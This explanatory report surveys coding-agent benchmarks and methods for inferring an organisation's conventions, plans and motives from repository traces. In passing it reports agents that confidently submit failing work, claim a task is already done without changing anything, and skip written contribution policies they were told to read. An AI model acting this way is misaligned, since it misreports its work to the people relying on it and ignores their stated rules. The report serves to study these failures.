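Many programmers follow the opposite advice, "You aren't gonna need it". They write what the current request needs and add anything else when somebody asks for it. Unused flexibility takes time to write, and everyone who later reads the code has to understand it. The change may also arrive in a different form from the one the designer expected. Parnas also acknowledged that his second design would run more slowly unless programmers had special tools, because its modules call each other so often.

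The two positions are compatible in principle, since under the options formula, waiting is also better when the architecture costs more than the options are worth. In practice, they differ on how often anyone can forecast well enough to justify building early.

### The 25% threshold

Suppose the shop sells only in pounds, and a manager asks an agent to add gift vouchers. Storing a currency with each voucher would take five extra days to build and maintain. If the agent leaves it out and the shop later sells in euros, adding it will take 20 days. With a probability p that the shop will sell in euros, leaving it out has an expected cost of 20p days. Building it now pays if

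20p > 5, or p > 25%.

An agent that has only the repository might put the probability at 10%. It would then expect five days of work to save two, so it would leave the currency out. A manager who has seen the expansion plan and puts the probability at 60% would expect the same work to save 12 days and would include the currency. If 60% is right, the shop loses seven days on average through the agent's choice, and the agent could have avoided this by asking the manager. The agent's arithmetic is sound, and being better at programming would not have changed its answer.

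The threshold is higher if the early work may not fit the change. If there is a 50% chance that selling in euros will need a different voucher design, and therefore the full 20 days of work anyway, building early saves time on average only when p is above 50%.

Coding agents may also change how long the work takes. If they cut the later work from 20 days to eight while the early work still took five, the threshold would rise to 62.5%, and even the manager would wait. If they cut both by the same proportion, the threshold would stay at 25%, but a wrong guess would waste less time. They are less likely to reduce work outside the code, such as replacing vouchers that customers already hold.

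### How well people forecast change

Human developers are a fairer standard for an agent than perfect foresight. *How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change* (Lindvall and Sandahl, 1998) followed an industrial project for four years. In two of the project's releases, developers predicted which classes they would have to change to meet each new requirement. Most of the classes they named did need changing, but so did many they had not named. They were also unaware of their strengths and weaknesses at this task. Because the developers already knew the requirements, the study tested their knowledge of the code rather than their ability to foresee business needs.

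Lassing, Rijsenbrij and van Vliet, in *How Well can we Predict Changes at Architecture Design Time?*, came closer to testing whether people can foresee changes. In 1999 they asked people involved in a large Dutch customs system what might change, and drew up 13 scenarios. They later compared these with the 117 change requests submitted between September 1999 and February 2001. They set aside 61 requests that only corrected programming errors, which left 56.

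| Change requests | Foreseen | Not foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Complex | 2 | 9 |
| Not complex | 3 | 42 |

Nine of the 13 scenarios did not occur in that period. One of the two complex changes that the researchers had foreseen was a new business process. They had expected it to be easy because a separate component controlled the order of work, and they thought developers would only need to edit its tables. But the developers had to restructure the system because of dependencies between other components.

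One unforeseen request was to let several staff members work on a large declaration at the same time. The requirements stated that one person would handle each declaration, and almost every component relied on this assumption, but the architecture diagrams did not show it. An agent that read only the diagrams would have missed it too.

The study probably understates how well people forecast. Lassing and colleagues were looking for risky changes, not every change, and had interviewed mostly developers and few users. They also excluded planned changes, which should be the easiest to foresee, because nobody had documented them individually. Still, an agent that missed nine out of ten changes would have done about as well as the people in this study.

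### Hidden plans and unknown futures

Some changes surprise a designer only because nobody told her about them. Someone at Dutch customs knew about the planned changes, so an agent with access to the plans could have designed for them. But Lassing and colleagues suggest that some of the customs requests came from changes in national and EU regulations that were hard to predict, and more access to the organisation would not have helped much with those.

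In the voucher example, the manager's 60% forecast is better than the agent's 10% because a plan exists and only the manager has seen it. If the directors had never discussed selling abroad, the manager might forecast no better than the agent. The agent might do better if its training data covered how often similar shops expand, but the agent would still be estimating a probability, as with the undecided sale of Billing.

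*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how predictable later requests are from earlier ones. Its benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks based on public requests to 34 repositories. Each task starts with one request and adds groups of requirements later. Of the 147 later groups, 42 (29%) followed a direction that earlier requests supported. For 16 of those, earlier information also limited the exact behaviour, so an agent could have built them early at little risk. Another 85 (58%) depended on new information from the user or on a later discovery. Agents helped write the requirements, so the proportions may be quite different in real companies.

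Feng and colleagues also tested whether models do better with the whole specification from the start. Across 12 models, the success rate was 40.3% with everything given upfront and 51.6% with the requirements given in steps. This comparison does not isolate the effect of knowing the later requirements in advance, because models given everything upfront had to build it all in one session, while those given steps returned to the code with each new request.

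### SlopCodeBench

Even without a forecast, an agent could write code that is easy to extend in many directions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of each problem, an agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but no record of the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the internal structure.

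In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters rules about Python throughout the program has to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

None of the 15 models passed every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed 14.8% of all checkpoints. To pass a checkpoint, a program had to succeed on every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake could make it fail all the later checkpoints. When the earlier tests were excluded, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1%.

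The researchers also measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They gave each function a mass:

mass = CC × √SLOC

Cyclomatic complexity (CC) is the number of independent paths through the function, and SLOC is its number of lines of code. Erosion is the share of the program's total function mass that is in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a CC of 20, and ten functions of 25 lines, each with a CC of 2. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 10 each, so erosion is 200/300, or 0.67.

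Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the human-written repositories whose history the researchers could compare. It averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 across 473 human repositories. In one run, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, because the model wrote almost the same pair of branches for each of seven options instead of writing one shared function. The comparison with human repositories is loose because each checkpoint adds new features, while a human commit may change only a few lines.

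The researchers then tried two prompts meant to improve the code. The anti-slop prompt listed habits to avoid, such as very large functions and unnecessary checks. The plan-first prompt told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it was correct and then improve it. The table gives the share of checkpoints passed, followed by average erosion.

| Model | Plain prompt | Anti-slop | Plan-first |
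|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2%, 0.64 | 11.2%, 0.42 | 8.2%, 0.55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7%, 0.51 | 9.2%, 0.28 | 9.7%, 0.39 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8%, 0.49 | 9.2%, 0.21 | 8.2%, 0.29 |

Both prompts lowered erosion from the start, but the code generally still got worse with each checkpoint. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that improved over time. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average, and the pass rate fell in five of the six comparisons. Orlanski and colleagues list only one run for each combination, so the smaller differences may be chance. But there is no sign in the results that tidier code helped the agents pass later checkpoints.

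### SWE-Maintain

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly measured whether agents' code hinders the next change. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three tasks each, drawn from the histories of 50 Python repositories. An agent did each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The task and tests were the same both times, so the difference in results shows the effect of the inherited code.

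The researchers ran five coding systems with two models, which produced 1,996 pairs. In the table, success means passing the tests for the new task and for all earlier ones.

| Cases | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All later tasks | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent's code already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Agent's code passed earlier tests and had not already completed the new task | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% |

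Agents did much worse on their own code overall, but almost all of the loss came from code that was already failing earlier tests. Part of that loss comes from how success is defined, because an agent that inherits a failure has to repair it to succeed. Success on the new task's tests alone was still 7.6 points lower when the inherited code was already failing.

When the agent's own code had passed all the earlier tests, it was not a measurable disadvantage. The difference was 2.7 points in its favour (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1), which may be chance, but a disadvantage of more than half a point is unlikely. The agent had already done well in these cases, so the result may not apply to harder tasks.

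An agent's earlier change helped more when it had edited functions that the next task also needed to modify. The next task was then more likely to succeed where it had failed when starting from the developers' code, and it used about 14% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes). The researchers could identify those functions only from the developers' next change. An agent that knew about the next task might be able to choose them on purpose, but the study did not test this.

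Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a narrow fix caused trouble later. The task was to make a scheduling program run under Python 3, which lacks some names that the old code used. The developer defined the missing names once for the whole module, while the agent replaced them only where the task needed it. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code from the project's history used the old names elsewhere, and on the third task the agent's version failed eight of ten tests. The comparison favours the developer somewhat, because the people who wrote the later code could rely on those definitions. Still, the developer's broader fix suited the project's later code better, and no test at the time could have shown this.

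### How both results can hold

Agents can write increasingly eroded code without making the next task harder to complete. In SlopCodeBench, erosion had almost no correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate (−0.018) and a weak one with its cost (0.167). An agent can apparently still work with a 240-line function, though doing so may cost slightly more.

The tasks and models also differed. In SWE-Maintain, developers' changes were typically 17 lines long, and the agents worked in repositories that people had already structured. In SlopCodeBench, the agents designed the whole program and extended it over three to eight checkpoints, so damage had more time to build up. SlopCodeBench covered 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 and GPT 5.2 Codex to GPT 5.5, while SWE-Maintain used GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

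*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including some built on newer models, on 73 features from the histories of real repositories. It divided each feature into two to ten stages, 3.6 on average. The agents extended their own code without being told whether earlier stages had passed. They passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of whole features. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 83.6% of first stages and completing 49.3% of features.

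As in SWE-Maintain, the main problem was that agents carried errors forward. Agents met the next stage's new requirements 70.2% of the time after a stage that passed, but 22.6% of the time after one that failed. Inherited defects contributed to 72.9% of the failures in later stages, and in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The last two figures come from AI judges, whose labels closely matched a human reviewer's on a sample.

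When every earlier stage had passed, the pass rate stayed between 66.6% and 77.7% and did not fall as the feature grew. This supports the finding that an agent's own code is a sound basis for later work as long as it is correct. The evidence is weaker for difficult features, because few runs reached the later stages without an error.

None of these benchmarks measures whether an agent knows a company's business plans. The researchers gave the agent each written request when it was time to implement it, and the agent had no manager to ask or plan to look for. A failed checkpoint in SlopCodeBench could mean that the agent designed for the wrong future changes or that it misread the current specification. A direct test would give a random half of the agents the company's plans along with the first request, tell all of them to build only that request, and then compare how much work each group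 needed to make the planned changes.

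## Inferring an organisation from the traces it leaves

A coding agent without a business plan to read can still study the records of earlier work. Researchers have built tools that use such records to find a project's conventions and the groups its developers form. The third premise of the sceptical argument, that agents cannot recover organisational facts from these records, is therefore too strong. Motives and plans are harder to recover, because people with different motives can leave identical records.

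### What each trace can reveal

Most traces come from tools that developers use every day. A less familiar trace is the ownership file, which lists the people or teams who must approve changes to each folder.

| Trace | What an agent can learn | What it may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Which parts use each other, and what conventions most of the code follows | Whether a convention is a rule or a habit |
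| Co-change | Dependencies that the code doesn't show | Whether two files are related or only changed in the same mass renaming |
| Authorship | Who has worked on a part, and when they stopped | Whether they left, changed teams or had nothing more to do |
| Ownership files | Who is supposed to approve a change | Whether the list is up to date |
| Review comments | What reviewers object to, and who has the last word | Whether an objection is technical or political |
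| Tickets | What people asked for, and sometimes why somebody refused | What people asked for in conversation |
| Chat and mailing lists | Who talks to whom, and about what | Whether people who never write to each other talk in person |

An agent can learn more by combining traces, but first it has to work out which names belong to the same person. A developer may appear under her full name in the commit history and only as an email address on a mailing list. *Building the MSR Tool Kaiaulu* (2023) describes a program that matches identities by cleaning up the formatting, separating names from email addresses, and then comparing the results in pairs, allowing for names in reverse order.

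An agent that links any two developers who edited the same large file will link some whose work had nothing in common. *Classifying Developers into Core and Peripheral* (2016) instead uses the structure of the code to link developers who edited related lines. It cites earlier research in which networks built this way agreed with the developers' own perceptions.

### Finding groups of developers in email

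Open-source projects rarely have an organisation chart, so researchers have tried to reconstruct one from their records. Bird, Pattison and colleagues (2008), in *Latent Social Structure in Open Source Projects*, used the email archives of five projects, each with 66,000 to 133,000 messages. They linked two people whenever one replied to the other, and built a separate network for each three-month period.

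They then removed up to three people from each network. These were leaders or long-standing members who commented on almost everything, so their links hid the boundaries between groups. An algorithm divided the remaining people into groups by looking for the division with the highest modularity:

Q = Σ (eᵢᵢ − aᵢ²)

For each group i, eᵢᵢ is the share of all links that stay inside the group, and aᵢ is the share of all link ends that belong to its members. Subtracting aᵢ² from eᵢᵢ removes the share of links expected inside the group by chance. If there are two equally active groups and 90% of all links stay within a group, each group contributes 0.45 − 0.5² = 0.2, and Q, the sum, is 0.4. In real networks, values above 0.3 indicate strong groups.

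To check that the groups were real, the researchers shuffled each network about 30,000 times, keeping each person's number of links but changing who was linked to whom. The actual networks were far more modular than the shuffled ones. The groups were clearer in messages that mentioned specific files or functions than in messages about matters such as release plans and licences.

| Project | Average modularity, messages about code | Average modularity, other messages | Did members of a group edit more of the same files? |
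|---|---|---|---|
| Apache web server | 0.548 | 0.337 | Probably (p = 0.052) |
| Ant | 0.534 | 0.485 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Python | 0.473 | 0.312 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Perl | 0.567 | 0.423 | Unclear (p = 0.502, incomplete data) |
| PostgreSQL | 0.679 | 0.425 | Yes (p < 0.001) |

The study has no accuracy rate because the projects had no official teams to compare with the groups. Shared file edits were used as a substitute, and they support the groups in at least three of the five projects. But members of a group did not consistently work in neighbouring folders. One group in the Python project changed files all over the system while improving how Python frees unused memory, so an agent that inferred teams from the folder layout would have missed it.

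The algorithm also put each person in exactly one group. *Do Communities in Developer Interaction Networks align with Subsystem Developer Teams?* (2021) lets groups overlap, because the most active developers often belong to several.

Bird and colleagues used betweenness centrality to identify the people they removed. It measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others in the network. They report that earlier studies linked high centrality to status, power and managerial roles, in companies as well as in open-source projects. An agent could therefore use this measure to get some idea of who has informal influence without seeing an organisation chart.

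Companies are harder to study in this way. The five projects expected developers to hold all important discussions on a public mailing list, whereas employees can send private messages or walk over to someone's desk. *The Secret Life of Bugs* (Aranda and Venolia, 2009) combined case studies of bug fixing with a survey of software professionals. It found that the histories of even simple bugs depended on social and organisational knowledge that automated analysis of the records alone could not supply. The automated accounts of who had coordinated with whom were incomplete and often wrong.

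### How RepoNorm infers a convention

A convention is easier to check than a team boundary, because each piece of code either follows it or doesn't. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoNorm, a tool that looks for repository norms, the requirements and conventions for changing a project. Some norms are already written down. For example, the contribution guide for Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates, requires a changelog entry with every code change. RepoNorm uses a language model to extract such rules and then checks that the text supports them.

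Other norms are visible only as patterns in the code. He et al. illustrate how RepoNorm infers such a norm with the example of Jinja's filters, which are functions that transform a value inside a template.

1. **Propose a convention.** A model notices that the filters "first" and "random" both return a special "undefined" value when the input is empty. It proposes that every filter that turns a list into a single value does this.
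2. **Define the code it should cover.** RepoNorm lists all the functions in the file that contains the filters. It inspects all of them or a sample, and labels each as supporting the convention, contradicting it, irrelevant or unclear.
3. **Look for counterexamples.** The filters "first", "last", "random", "min" and "max" fit the convention. But "sum" normally returns zero for an empty list, and "join" returns an empty piece of text. RepoNorm also notes that "min" and "max" share a helper function, so they don't count as independent support.
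4. **Narrow the convention.** The new version covers only filters that pick one element from a list, which excludes "sum" and "join". RepoNorm then repeats the check.
5. **Consult the history.** Developers once moved the asynchronous filters (versions that can wait for data without holding up other work) next to the ordinary ones. They kept the "undefined" result when they did so, which supports the convention.

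RepoNorm accepts or rejects a norm only on evidence from the current code and documents, so history alone is not enough. If important questions remain open, it sets the norm aside for review. The coding agent receives the accepted norms, with the evidence for each, as a set of files arranged by the folders the norms apply to.

### How much RepoNorm helps

He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 tasks from six fairly small Python repositories. Three models did every task with and without its norms, and automated checks measured how many of the relevant norms each solution followed. The table shows the relative change in compliance.

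| Kind of norm | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All norms | +10.8% | +7.4% | +10.0% |
| Tests, documentation, changelogs and style | +45.4% | +34.9% | +31.6% |
| Behaviour and interfaces of the program | −0.4% | −1.0% | +3.1% |
| Norms not stated in the task | +17.7% | +11.3% | +14.6% |

The relative figures make the gains look larger than they are. DeepSeek's 45.4% gain, for example, was a rise from 34% to 49%, so the model still broke about half of the norms on tests, documentation and style. The models also produced working code more often with RepoNorm, by 5.8 to 9.1 percentage points, but these differences were not statistically significant.

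Most of the norms RepoNorm accepted were correct. An AI judge rated 86% of a sample of 300 as accurate in every detail, and its verdicts usually matched those of two human reviewers. But RepoNorm fully recovered only 35 of the 160 norms (22%) that the researchers had identified as relevant to the tasks. When a second AI model reviewed the doubtful candidates and accepted more of them, the share fully recovered rose to 52.5%, but accuracy fell to 75%. An agent therefore can't assume that no norm applies where RepoNorm has found none.

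In the invoice example, a tool like RepoNorm might find that most programs get invoices through Billing's interface and that one old report reads the tables directly. It could narrow the norm to exclude the report, but not tell whether Billing had agreed to this exception or had never found out about it.

### PRAXIS and the agent that doesn't know what to look for

A list of norms helps only if the agent consults it. The agent in *PRAXIS* that confidently submitted a failing solution never looked for the information it lacked. It was setting up a system that finds relevant passages before answering a question. The project put each user's question into a standard template before searching, so the stored passages needed the same template to match the questions well. The agent left this step out and also failed to register the new system's language model in a shared directory, where other parts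 of the program would look for it. Its code ran without an error message, and nothing in its written reasoning suggested that it had noticed anything missing.

When the researchers gave the agent the source code of everything its solution needed, its success rate rose by only about a fifth. Adding the agent's own summaries of that code made little further difference.

PRAXIS therefore makes the agent practise by rewriting existing functions. It deletes a function's body, keeps the name and description, and tells the agent to write a new body. It then runs both versions on the same inputs and shows the agent where the results differ. The agent has up to three rounds to correct its version, and if it still fails, it sees the original. PRAXIS extracts short lessons from these mistakes and attaches them to the function and to related parts of the program. The lessons appear automatically when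 an agent later opens or edits that code, so the agent doesn't have to recognise that it needs them.

The researchers tested PRAXIS on KoCo-Bench, a set of programming tasks in specialised projects, and kept the practice functions separate from the test functions. With PRAXIS, the share of tasks that DeepSeek-V3.2 completed rose from 19.1% to 32.1%, while the best competing method reached 27.5%. The result fell to 27.5% when the lessons came from reading the code instead of practising, and to 28.2% when a search for relevant lessons replaced automatic delivery. The benefit varied greatly between models. GPT-5.5 improved from 16.0% to 42.8%, but Qwen3.6-Plus only from 26.0% to 27.5%.

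*PRAXIS* recovers knowledge by comparing the agent's attempts with code that is already in the repository. This knowledge is therefore better described as implicit in the code than as tacit knowledge that exists only in developers' minds, which is how the paper describes it. Two engineers sorted a sample of 75 lessons and found mainly "business rules" (such as how a project scores the output of a model it is training), ways of using particular functions, unwritten assumptions about inputs and outputs, and conventions for handling errors. The categories do not include motives or plans.

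The method also needs an original function to compare with, so a company can't use it to test an agent's guess about what happened in a quarrel between two teams.

### A module that nobody has touched for two years

Suppose nobody has changed the online shop's tax module for two years, and a manager asks an agent to add a new kind of discount that affects tax. The lack of commits has at least four possible explanations:

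- The module is stable. It does its job, and the agent can change it with ordinary care.
- Developers fear it. The last change caused an outage, and they have worked around the module ever since. The agent should expect hidden dependencies and write more tests before changing anything.
- A manager has frozen it. The finance director has forbidden changes until an audit ends, so the agent should leave it alone.
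- The shop has abandoned it. A newer service now calculates the tax, and a change to the old module would have no effect.

No analysis of the commit history, however clever, could single out one of the four explanations, because they all predict two years without a commit. This is known as an identifiability problem. The agent therefore has to fall back on its prior assumptions about modules in general.

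Other evidence can help. Suppose the agent finds that three other parts of the program contain their own copies of the tax rules. The following table lists an invented starting probability for each explanation and an invented chance of finding such copies if that explanation is true. Each explanation's new probability is the product of its two numbers divided by the sum of the products for all the explanations.

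| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of finding copies | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 60% | 10% | 34% |
| Feared | 15% | 60% | 51% |
| Frozen | 5% | 30% | 9% |
| Abandoned | 20% | 5% | 6% |

Fear is now the most likely explanation, but the probability that someone has forbidden changes has also nearly doubled, because developers would copy the rules in that case too. The agent needs evidence that would be common under one explanation and rare under the others.

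| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Customers' orders use the module constantly, and it causes few faults | Records from the running system, tickets |
| Feared | Somebody reversed the last change within days, or an outage followed it | Commit history, incident reports |
| Frozen | An instruction names the module, who froze it and until when | Policy documents, rejected changes, the finance director |
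| Abandoned | No orders use the module, and no current team considers it theirs | Records from the running system, team managers |

Several of these sources are outside the repository. A ten-minute conversation with a developer might be more useful than any of them, though a new developer may not know about the freeze. More than one of the explanations can also be true at once. For example, developers might fear a module so much that they eventually replace it, then forget to delete it.

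### What an intact vase can show

An absence of change is more informative when people had an opportunity or reason to make one. If a module containing tax rates stayed unchanged for two years while the rates changed twice, it is unlikely to be both in use and working well. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues turned similar reasoning into an algorithm for robots in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019).

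In the paper's main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. Alice has been moving around the room for some time without breaking the vase. Since she would probably have broken it if she didn't care, the robot can infer that she wants it intact. The algorithm considers many possible sets of preferences. For each, it calculates how likely Alice would have been to leave the room in its present state, adding up the probabilities of all the routes she might have taken. It then chooses the preferences that make the present state most likely.

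A codebase also shows how people have worked in it over time. If dozens of programs could have read Billing's tables directly but all of them use the interface instead, somebody probably cares that they do. An agent could follow that pattern without being told to.

Shah and colleagues also describe cases where the inference fails, and each has a counterpart in software.

- Walking on a carpet leaves no mark, so the state of the room shows nothing about whether Alice minds. Similarly, a program that reads another team's data may leave no sign of whether that team objects.
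- In another room, a toy train is running and one battery is missing. Alice may want the train to run, or she may want to get rid of batteries, and the algorithm can hardly tell these preferences apart. A team that moves its code out of a shared library may likewise want independence, or may just want the library to be smaller.
- When the vase is far from any route that Alice would have taken, its condition shows almost nothing about her wishes, and the robot breaks it. If the invoice export is the company's first export, the auditors' log is like this vase. Nobody has had an occasion to write a log, so its absence is no evidence that the auditors don't want one.

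The experiments used small simulated rooms, and the researchers gave the algorithm each room's rules and the features that might matter, such as the number of broken vases. An agent in a real company would have to discover that auditors exist before it could ask what they want. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot might use its inferences to tell Alice about conflicts and ask her for more information, instead of just acting on those inferences.

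### Why more history may not reveal motives

Shah and colleagues had to assume that Alice acts fairly sensibly on her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed what goes wrong without an assumption of this kind. They describe a person's behaviour π as the product of two unknowns, a reward function R (what the person wants) and a planner p (how the person turns wants into actions):

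p(R) = π

An observer sees only the person's behaviour, π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any motive. The proof takes one line, because the planner can be one that produces the same behaviour whatever the person wants. This holds even if the observer can predict everything the person will ever do.

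Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed script. Another is that the person always wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. An explanation in which the person wants the opposite of what we would suppose, and is consistently bad at getting it, fits the same behaviour and is hardly more complicated than the sensible one.

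The team may leave the tax module alone because they want it unchanged, or they may want it gone but be too busy or too nervous to remove it. Another two years of commits might not show which. If the question is instead whether a module has been abandoned, records from the running system would show whether anything still uses it. Better access can settle a factual question like that, but answering a question about motives also requires assumptions about people.

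People make such assumptions all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so we must share some beliefs that we did not get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. A language model has probably absorbed many of them from human writing, and may guess a developer's motives about as well as a stranger would. The theorem allows for good guesses, but it means that they rely on what people are usually like, and the history of one repository may not show that a particular team is an exception.

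An agent that asks people questions also has to assume that their answers are usually honest, because an answer is one more piece of behaviour to interpret. That assumption is safer for a question about a deadline than for one about a quarrel. At the chemical company that Markus studied, for example, the official reason for having a single database left out the rivalry between two accountants.

### Code from an earlier organisation

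An agent's inference about an organisation may be out of date. Conway's law links software to the organisation that designed it, which may since have merged, split or lost most of its staff. Delivery and Marketing may keep separate address services because of a quarrel that nobody in either team remembers. An agent that inferred from the two services that the teams are hostile would have detected a real quarrel, but one that is over.

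Giving more weight to recent records helps in active parts of a system. Bird and colleagues, for example, built three-month networks, which let them follow how the groups changed. In the untouched tax module, however, all the records are old. The most frequent author may have left the company, and the team in the ownership file may no longer exist.

Conventions go out of date too. He and colleagues warn that changes to a repository can make RepoNorm's findings stale. Its historical search can reveal that developers retired or replaced a convention, but only if they changed the code. If a new head of engineering announces in a meeting that teams should stop using shared libraries, hundreds of existing files will still be evidence for the old convention on the day of the announcement.

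Most codebases also have many authors who wanted different things. Shah and colleagues modelled a single person in each room and left groups with different goals to future work. A design that looks deliberate may be a compromise nobody wanted, like the arrangement at the Athens plant in Markus's study.

### What the traces would show about the invoice export

An agent that could search every trace at Reporting and Billing would learn most about conventions and patterns of work, because people repeat them, so one misleading record matters little. It could see that other programs use Billing's interface, who reviews changes to it, and how long requests from Reporting usually wait. If earlier exports all write to a log, the agent could infer that this one should too, without learning that auditors require it.

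The quarrel would leave weaker signs. Direct reads of Billing's tables might stop in the week of the outage, and review comments might become shorter. But a code cleanup at Billing and busy reviewers could produce the same signs. The agent could reasonably suspect bad feeling between the teams. It would have much less basis for deciding who was angry or what would satisfy them.

The sale would probably leave the fewest traces, because the directors would keep it from the people who write the code and tickets. If they asked Billing's developers to separate their system from the rest of the company's, the work would appear in the commit history. Companies also do this to make a system easier to maintain, so the agent should raise its estimate of the probability of a sale only a little. That might be enough to favour the interface, which is a sensible choice anyway, but not to justify an expensive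 design that would be useful only if the sale went ahead.

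## How often agents miss unstated rules and ignore written ones

An agent may break a rule that it could have worked out from the traces, or even one that it has read. If the finished invoice export writes no log, there are three possible reasons:

- **The agent could not find the rule.** The auditors' policy is in the finance department's files, and no earlier export writes a log.
- **The agent did not look for the rule.** The policy was in a folder that it never opened.
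- **The agent knew the rule and did not follow it.** It read the policy, then forgot it or applied it wrongly.

The code looks the same whether an agent couldn't find a rule, didn't look for it, or knew it and didn't follow it, but the remedies differ. An agent that can't find a rule needs access to it or someone to ask. One that doesn't look needs to be given the rule directly. If the agent already knows the rule, more documents won't help, and somebody has to check its work. To tell these failures apart, researchers have to control what the agent is told or record what it opens.

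### Brief's planted decisions

*Context-Augmented Code Generation* reports a benchmark by two employees of Brief, a company that sells a tool for giving coding agents a team's recorded decisions. They planted in Brief's tool 15 decisions about a small web application. They wrote eight tasks, each involving two or three decisions that an agent would probably get wrong. Each decision was worth one to three points depending on its importance, for a total of 41.

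Claude Code had only the codebase in one arm and the codebase plus Brief in the other. It did each task three times in each arm, using Claude Opus 4.6 for planning and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for writing code. It scored 19 points (46%) without Brief and 39 (95%) with it.

The paper classifies each decision by whether the code gives any sign of it. Adding the points for each class gives the following totals.

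| Sign of the decision in the code | Points available | Points scored without Brief |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 18 | 13 |
| Partial | 18 | 6 |
| None | 5 | 0 |

Only five of the 22 lost points were for decisions that left no sign in the code. Twelve were for decisions with a partial sign, typically a function that the agent could see without knowing that the team required it. According to the paper's abstract, the agent followed every visible decision, but the detailed results show that it missed three, such as keeping tests next to the code they test.

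One task accounts for five of the lost points. A manager asked for a long list of users to be split into pages. The agent found some existing code for this, concluded that the work was already done and changed nothing. It was wrong about the code, and could have avoided the mistake without knowing more about the company.

### The export task

One of Brief's tasks closely resembles the invoice export. The request was to add a button to a dashboard that lets users choose a date range, see how many records it covers and download them. Three planted decisions applied:

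- Every export must use a particular logging function, because the company needs a record for SOC-2, a security audit (three points).
- The date range must use the team's current date picker and not an old one that still appears elsewhere in the code (two points).
- The button must have the style for actions that don't change data (one point).

Without Brief, the agent copied the right date picker and button style from existing code. Its export worked but kept no log, so the agent scored three out of six. The logging function was in the codebase, but nothing there indicated that exports had to use it. With Brief, the agent retrieved the rule and the reason for it. It scored five because it logged the export under a non-standard name in one of the three runs.

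The same logging rule applied to two other tasks. In one, the agent without Brief had to let administrators delete many items at once and log the action. It chose a different logging function, whose records don't match the format of the compliance report. In the other, it had to build a page for viewing the audit log, and it found the right function and used it for the page's own export. The agent was more likely to find the rule when the task led it to the code that contained evidence of the rule.

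A written comment could be enough to convey a team's constraint. In another task, the team had frozen the authentication code because of SOC-2, and a comment in the file explained this. The agent read the comment and left the code alone. A similar comment in the online shop's tax module would have ruled out three of the four explanations for why the module had gone unchanged.

The 49-point gap between the arms has several possible causes besides context. The agent with Brief also had a planning stage, which turned the decisions into conditions that the finished work had to meet, and it could consult Brief while coding. It had 30 minutes for each task, while the agent without Brief had five. Runs without Brief lasted about five minutes on average, so the time limit may have cut some of them short.

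The benchmark's design also favours the product. Brief's employees chose decisions that an agent would struggle to see, and scored the agent on the same decisions their tool retrieves. The paper acknowledges this and recommends testing the planning stage and the context separately. Until somebody does, the benchmark is good evidence that agents miss decisions that leave little or no trace in the code, but not of how common such decisions are in real companies.

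### Written policies that agents did not look up

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow written rules. Its benchmark, SWE-CC, contains 823 mandatory policies from the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects. For example, SymPy, a mathematics library, limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters. For each policy, a short program checks whether the policy applied to the agent's work and whether the agent complied.

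An agent can't rely on general good habits to follow these policies. Only 1.5% of the policies closely resembled one in another project, and some contradict each other. For example, Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask forbids one.

The agents did 500 tasks, each involving fixing a bug and preparing the whole contribution, including the commits and a description for reviewers. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each in two harnesses. They gave every agent a link to the policies and told it to look at them before starting.

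The agents violated 43.1% of the policies that applied. They tried to fetch a policy document in only 28.9% of runs and obtained some of its text in 12.6%. Some attempts failed because the harness cut off the output or the agent mishandled unusual characters. GPT-5.6 Luna tried to fetch a document in 50% of runs in one harness and 76% in the other, but Kimi K2.5 tried in fewer than 4% of runs in either harness.

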